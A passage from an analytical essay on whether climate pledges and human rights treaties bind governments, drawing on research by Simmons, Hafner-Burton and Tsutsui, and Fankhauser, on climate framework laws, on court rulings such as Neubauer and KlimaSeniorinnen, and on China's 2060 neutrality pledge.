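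Suppose that Green would choose a cut of 30%, Brown 15% and the median voter 20%. Suppose also that shaming hurts either party exactly as much as Brown would lose by cutting 30% instead of 15%. A Green government that cares only about policy then pledges 30%, because Brown would keep that pledge if it won. If shaming hurt only a quarter as much, Green would pledge 22.5%, the highest pledge Brown would keep. Shaming is therefore one thing that could hold a new government to its predecessor's promise. The successor who wanted to cut 12% but inherited a pledge of 20% keeps it if shaming would hurt at least as much as cutting the extra eight points.

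A Brown government that cares mainly about winning elections has an incentive to pledge more than it intends to deliver. With shaming at its original strength, Green would keep any pledge up to about 51%, so Brown pledges 51%. Voters can work out that Green would cut 51% and Brown only 15%. They want 20%, so they lean towards Brown. Brown expects foreign criticism but accepts it to stay in office. The most ambitious pledges can therefore come from the party least likely to keep them, and stronger shaming makes this tactic more effective because Green would keep even larger pledges.

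Voters in this model consider the future costs of each party's policies and do not punish broken promises in themselves. Tingley and Tomz's participants, however, cared about broken promises. If real voters do too, Brown would lose some support for planning to break its promise, which would make an inflated pledge less attractive.

Melnick and Smith open with a British case. In December 2020 Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars and the phase-out of gas boilers, hoping to make Labour look like the expensive choice. Sunak's delay fits the model, but they do not show that Johnson chose the target to trap Labour. Other issues dominated the 2024 election, which the Conservatives lost.

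### What the people who write pledges have in mind

Fransen and Meckling (2026), in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, interviewed 40 policymakers and experts who knew the climate pledges of 16 countries well, from Ethiopia and Costa Rica to China and the United States. They found that some governments use pledges to constrain their successors. Costa Rican officials expected the next administration to want a different climate policy and thought they could not pass a law in time, so they put their commitments into the country's pledge to make them harder to undo.

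Such cases were not typical. When interviewees described using pledges to influence others, 85% of their references were to foreign audiences. They wanted to attract climate finance, gain status, keep their country's credibility or persuade other countries to do more. Winning elections was not among the nine main objectives that Fransen and Meckling identified, though officials may be reluctant to admit that motive.

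Elections can even weaken a leader's interest in keeping a pledge, because targets fall due years later, usually under someone else. An interviewee from one democracy described the president's reasoning about a 2030 target: "I'm not going to be held accountable if it doesn't work." If a target is missed after the leader who set it has left office, voters who dislike broken promises can't vote that leader out, though they may blame the government that inherited the pledge.

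The least democratic countries in the sample put the most emphasis on credibility, although theories of voter punishment had suggested that democracies would. Across the 16 countries, the correlation between democracy and concern for credibility was −0.68. This result is exploratory and the sample is small, but an interviewee from a one-party state offered a plausible reason. Leaders there expect the same party to be in power in 2050, so they want to be sure they can deliver what they promise.

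Citizens under authoritarian rule do sometimes argue about climate commitments in public. *Exploring Iranian sentiments on the Paris Agreement* (2025) describes a Twitter debate that often turned to the government's failings. Some users were rebutting claims that the agreement had caused power cuts, so public attention can also make an international commitment a scapegoat. But the concern for credibility that Fransen and Meckling measured was about governments' standing with other states and did not depend on voters. It also led governments to pledge less. Interviewees said that governments worried about missing a target chose one they were confident of reaching. Such governments would rarely give anyone cause to shame them and would have excellent records of compliance, as the sceptics expect of governments that promise little.

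## How activists use international promises: evidence from human rights

Voters rarely notice a broken pledge until someone points it out, and the people with most reason to point it out are those who would benefit if the government kept it. The long record of human rights treaties shows what such people can achieve without much help from abroad. Foreign help is limited because a government that tortures prisoners usually does little direct harm to other countries, and no foreign government will retaliate by torturing its own citizens.

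Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, agreed with the sceptics that governments seldom enforce these treaties against one another. She argued that the treaties work through domestic politics in the countries that ratify them (formally accept them as binding).

### How a treaty enters domestic politics

The mildest effect is on the political agenda. A government may have nothing against banning child soldiers but never get round to it. Once other countries have negotiated a treaty on the subject, the government must decide whether to ratify it, and doing nothing starts to look like opposition. This affects only governments that are already sympathetic, and Simmons expects it to produce new laws more than changes in practice.

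A ratified treaty also gives people something to cite in court. In some countries it becomes domestic law automatically, while in others parliament must first pass a statute. Israeli activists cited the Convention Against Torture in the litigation that led their Supreme Court to rule against certain interrogation methods. Parliament could still have authorized those methods, but only by voting for them openly. These lawsuits depend on judges who are willing to rule against the government, so Simmons expects them to matter most where courts are independent.

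Most of her theory concerns people who organize to demand their rights. They weigh what they would gain against the chance of getting it:

expected value of mobilizing = value of success × probability of success

A treaty can raise the value by persuading people that they are entitled to something. Simmons cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's research on indigenous women in Hong Kong who sought property rights. They made more progress when they based their case on the UN convention on discrimination against women than when others could dismiss it as a family squabble.

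Ratification can also raise activists' chance of success. Legislators who voted for a treaty find it awkward to dismiss people who quote it. Opposition politicians may take up the cause to embarrass the government, lawyers may offer to help, and businesses that depend on foreign trade may want to avoid friction abroad. Many of these allies want the government to comply even though they care little about the right itself.

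Simmons expects treaties on civil and political rights to have the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. The invented numbers below illustrate why. In this example, ratification raises both the value and the probability of success by a fifth.

| Type of country | Value of success | Probability of success | Expected value without the treaty | Expected value with the treaty | Gain |
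|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 90 | 8% | 7.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Partly democratic | 50 | 40% | 20.0 | 28.8 | 8.8 |
| Stable democracy | 10 | 72% | 7.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

People in an autocracy have a strong motive to demand rights but almost no means of winning them, while people in a democracy have the means but already enjoy most of what the treaty promises. The numbers don't account for the risk of making demands, which in an autocracy may include prison, so they probably overstate the treaty's chances there. Simmons also expects governments to resist more when a right threatens their hold on power. Sending more girls to school usually doesn't threaten a ruler's position, but allowing the opposition to speak freely could.

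### What Simmons found

To test the theory, Simmons analyzed civil liberties, torture and the rights of women and children in many countries. She controlled for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year. Governments that already intend to protect rights may be more likely to ratify, so she also looked for reasons to ratify or stay out that had little to do with a government's intentions. Some governments that support a treaty's aims stay out because their legal system makes joining burdensome, and some that don't support them join because their neighbors have.

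Her results for torture fit the theory best. Ratifying the Convention Against Torture made severe torture less likely, except in the most stable democracies and autocracies. For women's rights, ratification was associated with better access to education, employment and reproductive health care, especially in countries without an official religion. Results for other rights were mixed. Governments that ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights interfered less with religious practice, but their trials did not become much fairer. Ratifying a separate agreement against the death penalty was strongly associated with abolishing it, though a government has little reason to ratify such an agreement unless it has stopped executing people or is about to.

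Selection may also explain the torture result, because partly democratic countries are often changing quickly. A government that has just replaced a dictatorship may ratify the convention and stop torturing prisoners in the same year, for the same reason. Using neighbors' decisions may not solve this problem, since democracy also tends to spread from one country to the next. Simmons and Hopkins had raised a similar objection to von Stein's model.

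Simmons's case studies therefore matter because they can show people using the promise. In Japan, women's groups used the convention on discrimination to lobby for equal treatment at work. In Colombia, women's groups cited it when they demanded a constitutional right to basic health care. That right became a crucial argument in a 2006 case in which the court allowed abortion when the mother's life was at risk.

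In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) conceded that no single indicator, estimate or story proved her case. She had not shown that treaties were the most important influence on human rights, and she thought democracy, peace and development would do much for human rights on their own. She also accepted that she had paid too little attention to regional courts and institutions.

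Simmons later tested whether people care about the promise itself. She asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half also read that the Convention Against Torture, which their country had ratified, banned such abuse. Reading this raised the share who answered yes from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. But she recruited the participants at a university and academic conferences, and the general public may care less about treaties.

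### Promises followed by repression

Earlier studies were much more discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined 166 countries and five areas of human rights. Of the countries with the worst records of genocide, 47% had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of those with no recorded genocide. In her statistical analysis, ratification was often associated with worse human rights practices. She suggested that governments earn credit for taking a position, whether or not they act on it.

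Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found much the same in 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. Using annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, they scored each government on a five-point scale for how much it murdered, tortured, abducted and imprisoned people for political reasons. After controlling for past repression, democracy, income, trade and population, they found that governments that had ratified more of the six main human rights treaties treated people worse. The same was true of each treaty taken singly, except the one on racial discrimination, which had no clear relationship with repression.

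They explain this with the "paradox of empty promises". A repressive government ratifies a treaty to gain respectability, knowing that nobody will enforce it. Ratification may even help the government deflect criticism while it represses more people. But as more governments make empty promises, the treaty's standards gain legitimacy, and activists can use them to pressure all these governments. In the same data, governments repressed less when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organizations.

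Both parts of this explanation have problems. If ratification shields a government from criticism, someone abroad should give it credit for ratifying. Simmons and Richard Nielsen looked for such credit in 3,625 State Department press briefings and found none for ratifying human rights treaties. Amnesty was no less critical of governments that had ratified, and ratification brought no detectable increase in aid, trade or investment.

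The evidence about activists is indirect too. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui estimated the effect of treaties separately from the effect of membership in international organizations, and they expected membership to help even in countries that had ratified no treaties. Their figures therefore don't show that activists achieved more where they had a promise to cite. People can also join such organizations more easily where the government leaves them alone, so membership could correlate with better human rights practices even if it didn't cause them.

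Most governments that ratified the Convention Against Torture promised more than they were already doing. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, which covers 1987 to 2004, reports that 81% of the parties violated the convention in the year they ratified it and that an average of 83% violated it each year. Selection can still distort the results, but it may do so by making the treaty look harmful. An autocrat who faces growing opposition may ratify a treaty to placate it and use torture to suppress it. Simmons found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to ratify treaties towards the end of their time in power. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for selection by using information from earlier years to predict repression, but this would not account for a threat to the government that their data didn't measure.

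The standards used to score governments' human rights records may also have changed. If the State Department and Amnesty gradually became stricter, a government that behaved identically in 1979 and 1999 would get a worse score in 1999. It would probably also have ratified more treaties by then, so an analyst could mistake stricter reporting for harm done by the treaties. Adjusting for time makes a large difference to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results, in which negative numbers mean more repression.

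| Adjustment for time | Estimated effect of each additional treaty | Statistically significant at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.069 | Yes |
| Separate level for the period after the Cold War | −0.043 | No |
| Separate level for every year | −0.034 | No |

The last estimate also drops the control for past repression, so the time adjustment may not account for the whole difference. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for a change in reporting and found that, for 15 countries that ratified the Convention Against Torture, the State Department wrote no more about torture three years after ratification than three years before. That makes a sudden increase in scrutiny unlikely, but the check could have missed a slow tightening of standards in every country. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss built a statistical model that allowed the standard to change over time.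 In his estimates, human rights had improved, and countries that had ratified the torture convention had better records than those that had not.

Stricter reporting could also hide an improvement. Posner's *What has been the effect of the Convention Against Torture?* plots countries' average torture scores for the five years before and after they ratified, and shows no average improvement. But the graph combines all types of government, including many in which Simmons predicts little effect, and has no comparison group of countries that didn't ratify. In *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023), Simmons attributes some of the most persistent scepticism to legal scholars who distrust quantitative methods in general. That can't explain the doubts of von Stein or of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, who use such methods themselves. There is little reason to think that human rights treaties cause repression,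 and fairly good but disputed evidence that they help in partly democratic countries.

### Does the promise have to be law?

Unlike most self-set pledges, all of these treaties are legally binding. In *Ersatz Treaties*, Swaine (2012) asks a related question, whether a country could get the same benefits by writing the treaty's rights into its own statutes or constitution without joining the treaty.

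Swaine thinks domestic law could achieve most of what Simmons credits to treaties. Another country's constitution can put a new idea on the national agenda, and judges are usually more comfortable with domestic law than with treaties. Constitutions also bind later governments at least as firmly as treaties do. In Colombia, campaigners gained from presenting women's rights as internationally recognized, which did not strictly require Colombia to have ratified a treaty. Taiwan could not formally join the treaty on civil and political rights because the UN does not recognize it as a state, so it put the treaty into domestic law. Swaine suspects that the distinctive advantages of a treaty come from the reactions of other governments and international bodies, which Simmons had played down.

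Simmons replied that treaties and domestic law reinforce each other. With Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, she had found that countries that ratified the treaty on civil and political rights later wrote constitutions that resembled it more closely.

Swaine's argument is only partly encouraging for self-set pledges, because his substitutes are still law and citizens can rely on a statute in court. They can't do that with a pledge unless parliament or a court gives it legal force. Pledges also lack some of the effects of ratification. A president can usually announce a target without asking the legislature, so no legislator has voted for it. And because other countries' negotiators help shape a treaty, it can put issues on a government's agenda that the government could have left out of its own pledge.

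Public mobilization depends less on legal force, because campaigners can accuse a government of hypocrisy for breaking any public promise. Regular reviews give them occasions to do so. According to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, research by Simmons and Cosette Creamer found that governments' reports on their own compliance with human rights treaties led to better domestic policies.

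Human rights promises also differ from climate targets in who benefits. A torture ban protects identifiable people, whose families will often campaign for them. Supporters of a climate target are harder to organize because it benefits nearly everyone a little, and many of those people live abroad or are not yet born.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known test of a non-binding promise began in August 1975, when 35 governments signed the Helsinki Final Act, including those of the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. In return it agreed to provisions on human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to more practical ones on reuniting families, travel and the work of journalists. The signatories negotiated every clause together, so the Act was not a self-set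 pledge. But they stated that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty, and no court could enforce it.

Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of violations and sent it to the governments that had signed. Activists soon formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, the founders of Charter 77, a petition and protest movement, cited the Final Act and two UN human rights treaties that their government had ratified.

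Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in internal exile. Another founding member, Anatoly Shcharansky, received 13 years. By September 1982 the state had imprisoned or exiled so many members that the few who were still free closed the Moscow group. In the short run, the promise did not restrain the Soviet government, and it helped draw people into activity that got them imprisoned or exiled. Simmons's theory predicts roughly this result for a stable autocracy.

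Supporters of the Final Act point to later events abroad. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and American activists founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch. At follow-up meetings in Belgrade and Madrid, Western diplomats raised the cases of imprisoned activists. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these pressures helped end communist rule. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite his work as an exception among earlier studies because, like them, he describes governments making empty commitments that activists then exploit.

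Other scholars give the Final Act a much smaller role. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to keep allied governments in power by force also mattered greatly, and it came a decade after Helsinki. Charter 77 relied on binding treaties too, so its arguments don't isolate the effect of a non-binding promise. The Final Act seems more likely to have helped create an organized opposition and foreign contacts that became useful once the system weakened. Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, became president of Czechoslovakia in December 1989. Charter 77 had survived repression, but without the changes in Moscow it might have remained a small group of dissidents for many more years.

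Campaigners can therefore use a promise that has no legal force, but they need to be organized to do much with it. The Moscow group had scientists and experienced dissidents who could document abuses and reach foreign journalists. Campaigners also need enough freedom to act, and the Soviet groups had very little until the late 1980s. The promise must also be specific. A Soviet citizen whom officials stopped from joining a spouse abroad could cite the provisions on reuniting families, but a general commitment to friendly relations would not have helped. Governments that draft their own pledges know this, and one that expects trouble from campaigners can make its promise too vague for them to use against it.

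## How climate pledges become national laws that courts enforce

A parliament can give a climate pledge legal force by writing it into a climate framework law, a statute that sets the general direction of climate policy. These laws usually include emissions targets, duties for ministers and an independent body to check on them. Averchenkova and Chan counted 75 of these laws in 69 countries in October 2025, more than 30 of which set legally binding emissions targets. CleanTechnica's *All Paris Agreement Signees Have At Least One Climate Policy* (2018) gave a much higher figure, 139 countries, probably because it included government plans that no parliament had passed.

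Ireland's climate law, for example, sets a target of climate neutrality by 2050. An independent council proposes carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions over five years, and the government must approve a budget for each period. The environment minister then divides the budget into ceilings for sectors such as transport and farming, and updates a plan every year for staying under them. The council reviews progress annually, and a parliamentary committee can call the minister in to explain. The five-year budgets may matter to leaders who care little about a 2050 target, because a budget can run out while they are still in office.

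### Whether international promises produced the laws

Some of the laws are older than the pledges they now support. In 2008, seven years before the Paris Agreement, Britain passed its Climate Change Act, which many countries later used as a model. Ireland passed the first version of its climate law in the same month governments adopted the agreement.

National climate lawmaking peaked in 2009–2013, before the 2015 Paris Agreement, at more than 120 laws a year, according to *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020). GLOBE (2025), a network of legislators, credits Paris with an extraordinary surge from about 54 climate laws and policies to more than 5,000, but it measures that increase from 1997, 18 years before the agreement. CleanTechnica reported that of the 106 laws and policies countries introduced between the Paris Agreement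 and a 2018 count, 28 mentioned the agreement.

Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, examined 419 laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012, before the Paris Agreement. They compared countries with obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, most of them industrialized, with the rest.

| Period | Laws per country per year, with Kyoto obligations | Laws per country per year, without |
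|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1994–1997 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1998–2001 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2002–2005 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 2006–2009 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The difference is statistically significant only in 2002–2005 and 2006–2009. That timing fits the Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed in 1997 and had to comply with from 2008, but rich countries may just have taken up climate policy earlier. After controlling for other factors, Fankhauser and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in the four years after Kyoto, even among countries with obligations under it.

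Summits had a clearer effect on their hosts. In the year a country hosted the annual UN climate conference and the two years after, it passed roughly twice as many laws as the model otherwise predicted. Hosts showed no such increase in the two years before, which makes it less likely that they volunteered because they were already preparing laws. Other summits may have a similar effect. Matthew Lockwood, cited by Fankhauser and colleagues, argued that the 2005 G8 summit at Gleneagles in Scotland helped create the public concern that led to Britain's 2008 Act. But few countries host a summit, so hosting can explain only a small share of the world's climate laws.

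Their most prominent finding is that countries passed more laws when other countries had already passed many, which they interpret as governments learning from one another. But their model already controls for anything that changed worldwide from year to year, including the total number of climate laws. In any given year, then, one country can face more foreign laws than another only by having fewer of its own. The result may therefore mean that countries with few laws had more left to pass.

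There is better evidence that Paris shaped what the laws contain. Germany's 2019 law names the Paris temperature goal as its basis, and New Zealand wrote the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into its law the same year. But governments negotiated these goals together, and the laws are less closely tied to each country's own pledge (NDC). Germany and Ireland share a single NDC with the rest of the European Union, and New Zealand's law does not require domestic policy to match the country's NDC.

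### What changed in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand

For *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues interviewed 73 people about the laws in these three countries: 33 in New Zealand, 21 in Ireland and 19 in Germany. They spoke to officials, campaigners, researchers, businesspeople and others between July 2023 and January 2024.

The most concrete changes were in staffing and money. According to one Irish interviewee, no local authority had anyone working on climate action before parliament strengthened the law in 2021, and afterwards all of them did. A researcher in New Zealand explained that laws have this effect because department heads with limited budgets fund what the law requires first. Officials who want more money can also tell the finance ministry that the government has already committed to the work.

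Small differences in a law's wording greatly changed its effect. Irish public bodies must make decisions "consistent with" the national climate plan, and interviewees said this had led departments that previously paid little attention to emissions to get involved. In New Zealand, public bodies may take the targets into account "if they think fit", and the courts have confirmed that this creates no general duty to do so.

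New Zealand's government has to respond to advice from its Climate Change Commission, while Germany's can ignore its council of climate experts. When New Zealand's Cabinet didn't follow the commission's advice on prices in the emissions trading scheme, a group of lawyers sued, and the Cabinet accepted that it should follow the advice. According to Averchenkova and Chan, evidence from Ireland's advisory council helped justify a higher carbon tax and an end to subsidies for burning peat and coal.

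Two-thirds of the interviewees said the laws had improved how government handles climate policy, and about half said they had improved the policies themselves. Few credited the laws with lower emissions. The early versions of the Irish and New Zealand laws had not noticeably changed the path of emissions, and at the time of the study all three countries were on course to miss their targets.

These interviews are good evidence of how a law works inside a government, because officials can describe budget requests they made themselves, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Everyone interviewed had taken part in their country's climate debate, and several had campaigned for the law. Nobody from a German company agreed to take part. The study also has no comparison country without a law, so it can't separate the law's effects from those of the politics that produced it. Ireland's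 Green Party, for example, entered government in 2020 and might have hired many of the same people without the 2021 changes.

### Whether climate laws reduce emissions

Eskander and Fankhauser looked for an effect on emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, using 1,092 laws. They measured carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP, so that a recession would not look like a successful policy. Their main estimate is

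ln(emissions / GDP) = − 0.0078 × (laws from the past three years) − 0.0179 × (older laws) + other factors

where the other factors include income, temperature, trade, the business cycle and how well a country upholds the rule of law. Because the left side is a logarithm, each coefficient is approximately a percentage. A new law lowers emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. A country with two recent laws and five older ones would emit about 10% less than it would with none, since 1 − e^(−0.0156 − 0.0895) is about 0.10. Adding up all the countries, they estimate that climate laws prevented 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2016, which was more than the United States emitted that year.

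Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of this. An act lowered emissions per unit of GDP by about 2.5% in the long run, while executive orders had no statistically significant effect. A law's effect was also about nine times larger in the country with the strongest rule of law than in the one with the weakest. Both results are consistent with the idea that putting a promise into law helps. But governments that can get an act through parliament usually have broad support for climate policy, which could reduce emissions in other ways.

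Selection is a problem here too, because if a country's voters come to care more about the climate, its parliament may pass more laws while its companies and cities cut emissions voluntarily. The figures are also weak evidence about framework laws in particular, because Eskander and Fankhauser counted every kind of mitigation law, including solar subsidies and biofuel rules.

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing targets. It uses data on 3,917 policies in 43 large or rich economies from 2000 to 2022. On average, each additional policy was associated with a 0.055% drop in emissions per unit of GDP. This is much smaller than Eskander and Fankhauser's figure, partly because many of these policies were minor. In countries with a long-term target to cut emissions below their 1990 level, each policy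 was associated with a drop about three times as large. The association was weaker for targets that were only to slow the growth of emissions or to reduce them relative to GDP.

A target could plausibly have this effect by making investors and officials take individual policies more seriously. But most of the 1990-based targets date from the Kyoto Protocol, so the countries that had them were mostly European or other industrialized economies, which differ from other countries in many ways. Governments also negotiated the Kyoto targets with one another, so the targets were not purely self-set. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues could not estimate the effects of net-zero targets or independent advisory bodies, which are central features of the newer framework laws, because too few countries had them.

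They also conclude that a dedicated energy or climate ministry makes policies more effective, but their detailed results suggest the opposite, because each additional policy was associated with a smaller drop in countries with such a ministry. They acknowledge that their method cannot establish cause. They estimate that all these policies together prevented 3.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022. In a 2024 study, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues looked for sudden breaks in emissions soon after governments introduced policies. They estimated that the breaks they found over two decades accounted for a reduction of only 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Their method provides stronger evidence of cause but misses gradual effects.

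### How judges turned targets into duties

In the simplest cases, courts decide whether the government has done what the statute requires. Ireland's 2015 law obliged ministers to publish a plan that specified how the country would reach its goal for 2050. In *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Ireland* (2020), the Supreme Court found the government's plan far too vague and quashed it. The campaigners won under the statute, and the judges did not rule on whether the Irish constitution protects a right to a healthy environment. The following year, parliament amended the law to add carbon budgets and an emissions ceiling for each sector.

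In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), young people argued that Germany's 2019 climate law was too weak. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but it doesn't specify how much warming is acceptable. The Federal Constitutional Court used the Paris temperature goal because parliament had based the law on it. The judges relied on a government advisory council's estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed the country to emit nearly all of that by 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes emissions, later governments would have had to restrict people's freedom severely. The court therefore ordered parliament to set out a path for cuts after 2030.

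After the ruling, the German parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, even though the court had not struck down the 2030 target. More than half of the German and Irish interviewees in the LSE study named these two cases as important effects of their laws. The German ruling was probably not the only cause of the tighter targets, because the European Union had just raised its own 2030 target and a national election was five months away.

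Courts can sometimes rule against a government's climate policy without relying on a climate statute. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that weak climate policy endangered their health. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life. It noted that the country had missed its 2020 target and never calculated a national carbon budget or an equivalent limit. The Swiss government pointed to its NDC, but the judges did not accept it as a substitute for such a limit. The court let Switzerland choose its own remedy, and within months both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

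In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, concluded in an advisory opinion that governments do not have complete freedom over what they pledge in their NDCs. Each NDC must go further than the last and reflect the government's highest possible ambition, and together the NDCs must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court expects more from countries with greater historical emissions and more resources. A government must also make a serious effort to carry out its pledge.

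If national judges adopt this standard, a government could no longer defend a weak pledge by pointing out that the Paris Agreement lets it choose its own. That would limit how far governments can choose easy pledges, a practice that makes high compliance hard to interpret. But the opinion is not binding, and it gives no formula for calculating a country's share of the effort.

These famous victories are not typical. By the end of 2024, campaigners had filed 128 cases against governments over climate targets and policies and won just over 40% of those decided, according to Averchenkova and Chan. In *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) count a broader group of 215 cases against governments that have reached a country's highest court since 2015. More than half had outcomes that favored climate action, though Setzer and Higham warn that a favorable judgment does not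 automatically change policy.

### Whether the laws slowed the retreat

In Germany, 10 of the 13 interviewees who gave a view thought their country's climate law offered some protection against backsliding on long-term targets, as did 11 of 12 in New Zealand but only 4 of 9 in Ireland. Averchenkova and colleagues recommended winning support from all major parties before passing a law, so that a new government would be less likely to undo it.

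New Zealand's parliament passed its 2019 climate law almost unanimously, with the votes of the center-right National Party. In October 2025, a government led by the same party decided to lower the law's 2050 target for methane, which comes mostly from farming, from a cut of 24–47% to one of 14–24%. The Climate Change Commission had recommended a stricter target less than a year earlier. The law made the government reject that recommendation in public, but the government still chose to lower the target. It has also announced legislation to shield companies from liability for climate damage, according to Setzer and Higham.

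British Conservatives also voted for the 2008 Climate Change Act, but in October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if they won the next election. In May 2024, after Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had delayed several climate measures, the High Court ruled for the second time in two years that the government's plan for meeting the Act's carbon budgets was unlawful. Ministers had to write a new plan, but by the time it was published in October 2025, Labour was in power and wanted a stronger policy regardless of the ruling.

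Successful enforcement can also lead politicians to weaken the law. Germany's 2019 law set an annual emissions limit for each sector. If a sector exceeded its limit, the responsible ministry had to produce an emergency program. Transport repeatedly exceeded its limit, and in November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to act. In 2024 parliament replaced the annual test for each sector with a looser one for the whole economy, but kept the targets for 2030 and 2045.

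Governments have reversed climate laws before. Canada repealed its Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2012, and Australia repealed its carbon pricing law in 2014. Many of the best-known reversals were in English-speaking countries. This fits an earlier finding by Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *The political economy of passing climate change legislation*, that left-wing and right-wing governments passed similar numbers of climate laws, except perhaps in English-speaking countries.

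The United States has no national framework law, and in July 2025 Congress cut short many of the clean energy tax credits it had enacted in 2022. Opponents of the wider retreat have gone to court. About 20% of the American climate cases filed in 2025 sought to stop rollbacks, up from 13% during Donald Trump's first term, according to the Grantham Research Institute (2026). It is too early to tell how much climate policy these lawsuits will preserve.

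Climate Policy Lab's *Workshop on Designing Effective Climate Legislation* (2025) reported mixed evidence that climate laws keep policy stable when governments change, and later events support that assessment. So far the laws have protected distant targets better than the measures needed to reach them. A government that inherits a target of cutting emissions by 20% but wants to cut them by only 12% can leave the target in law and drop the policies, and it may be years before anyone wins a court ruling against it.

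## How China's 2060 carbon neutrality pledge moved through the state

China has neither competitive elections nor independent courts, so voters and judges can't hold its leaders to a climate target. If its pledges have changed anything at home, they have probably done so mainly through officials acting on instructions from above.

### A speech that surprised the officials

On 22 September 2020, President Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China would aim to reach carbon neutrality before 2060, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. He also said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030. The government had previously promised a peak "around 2030". Chai Qimin, a government climate adviser, told Sixth Tone that this could have meant as late as 2035.

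Bloomberg News reported the background to the pledge in *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020). Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had quietly spent more than a year modeling routes to net zero. Xie Zhenhua, who had been China's top climate diplomat for more than a decade, supervised them and submitted a proposal based on their work. It probably reached Xi through Han Zheng, the vice premier who oversaw the environment ministry. The leadership had not consulted most of the people who had helped shape earlier climate decisions. Days before Xi announced the pledge, European leaders urged him on a video call to set a neutrality goal, and he gave no hint that he was about to do so.

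The Tsinghua roadmap put off the fastest changes until after 2035. Two activists who had worked with Xie thought this helped it win approval from senior officials, who would probably have resisted an earlier peak in emissions. The researchers also recommended cutting carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, by more than 65% between 2005 and 2030, according to Climate Policy Lab's *Why China needs a carbon cap to achieve net zero by 2060*. Xi announced the same figure in December 2020.

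### From the speech to provincial targets

Months after the pledge, regional officials were still working out what it required of them, Physics World reported. The government put the goal into the national five-year plan in March 2021. It also set up a leading group, a committee of senior officials that coordinates ministries, with Han Zheng as its head.

More detailed instructions came in a package known as "1+N", made up of one guiding document and many plans for particular sectors and policies. According to Carbon Brief's *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate change?* (2021), the leadership sent the guiding document to provincial governments exactly a year after Xi's speech and published it on 24 October 2021. An action plan for the 2030 peak followed two days later, and China did not submit its updated NDC to the UN until 28 October. Hu Min, who runs a Beijing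 think tank, considered many of the domestic policies much stricter and more detailed than the NDC. The action plan, for example, capped the non-renewable share of electricity in transmission projects between regions at 50%, a rule absent from the NDC.

The central government divides national targets among the provinces, which divide them among cities (You, 2022, *Why China’s provinces are so important for action on climate change*). This system is older than the 2060 pledge. Beijing has applied it to carbon intensity since 2011, and very few local governments had missed their targets, according to Hu, who is cited in the same article.

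In Shanghai, the targets extend to districts and even shops. The Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's work plan for 2026 divides emissions targets between the city and its districts and introduces carbon budgets. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce scores city-owned retail groups on saving energy, and the city uses the scores in its performance reviews of its companies. A retail group can earn 30 points if enough of its largest energy users meet efficiency benchmarks. Part of the score rewards paperwork, since a group can earn another four points for setting up its own leading group and writing some rules.

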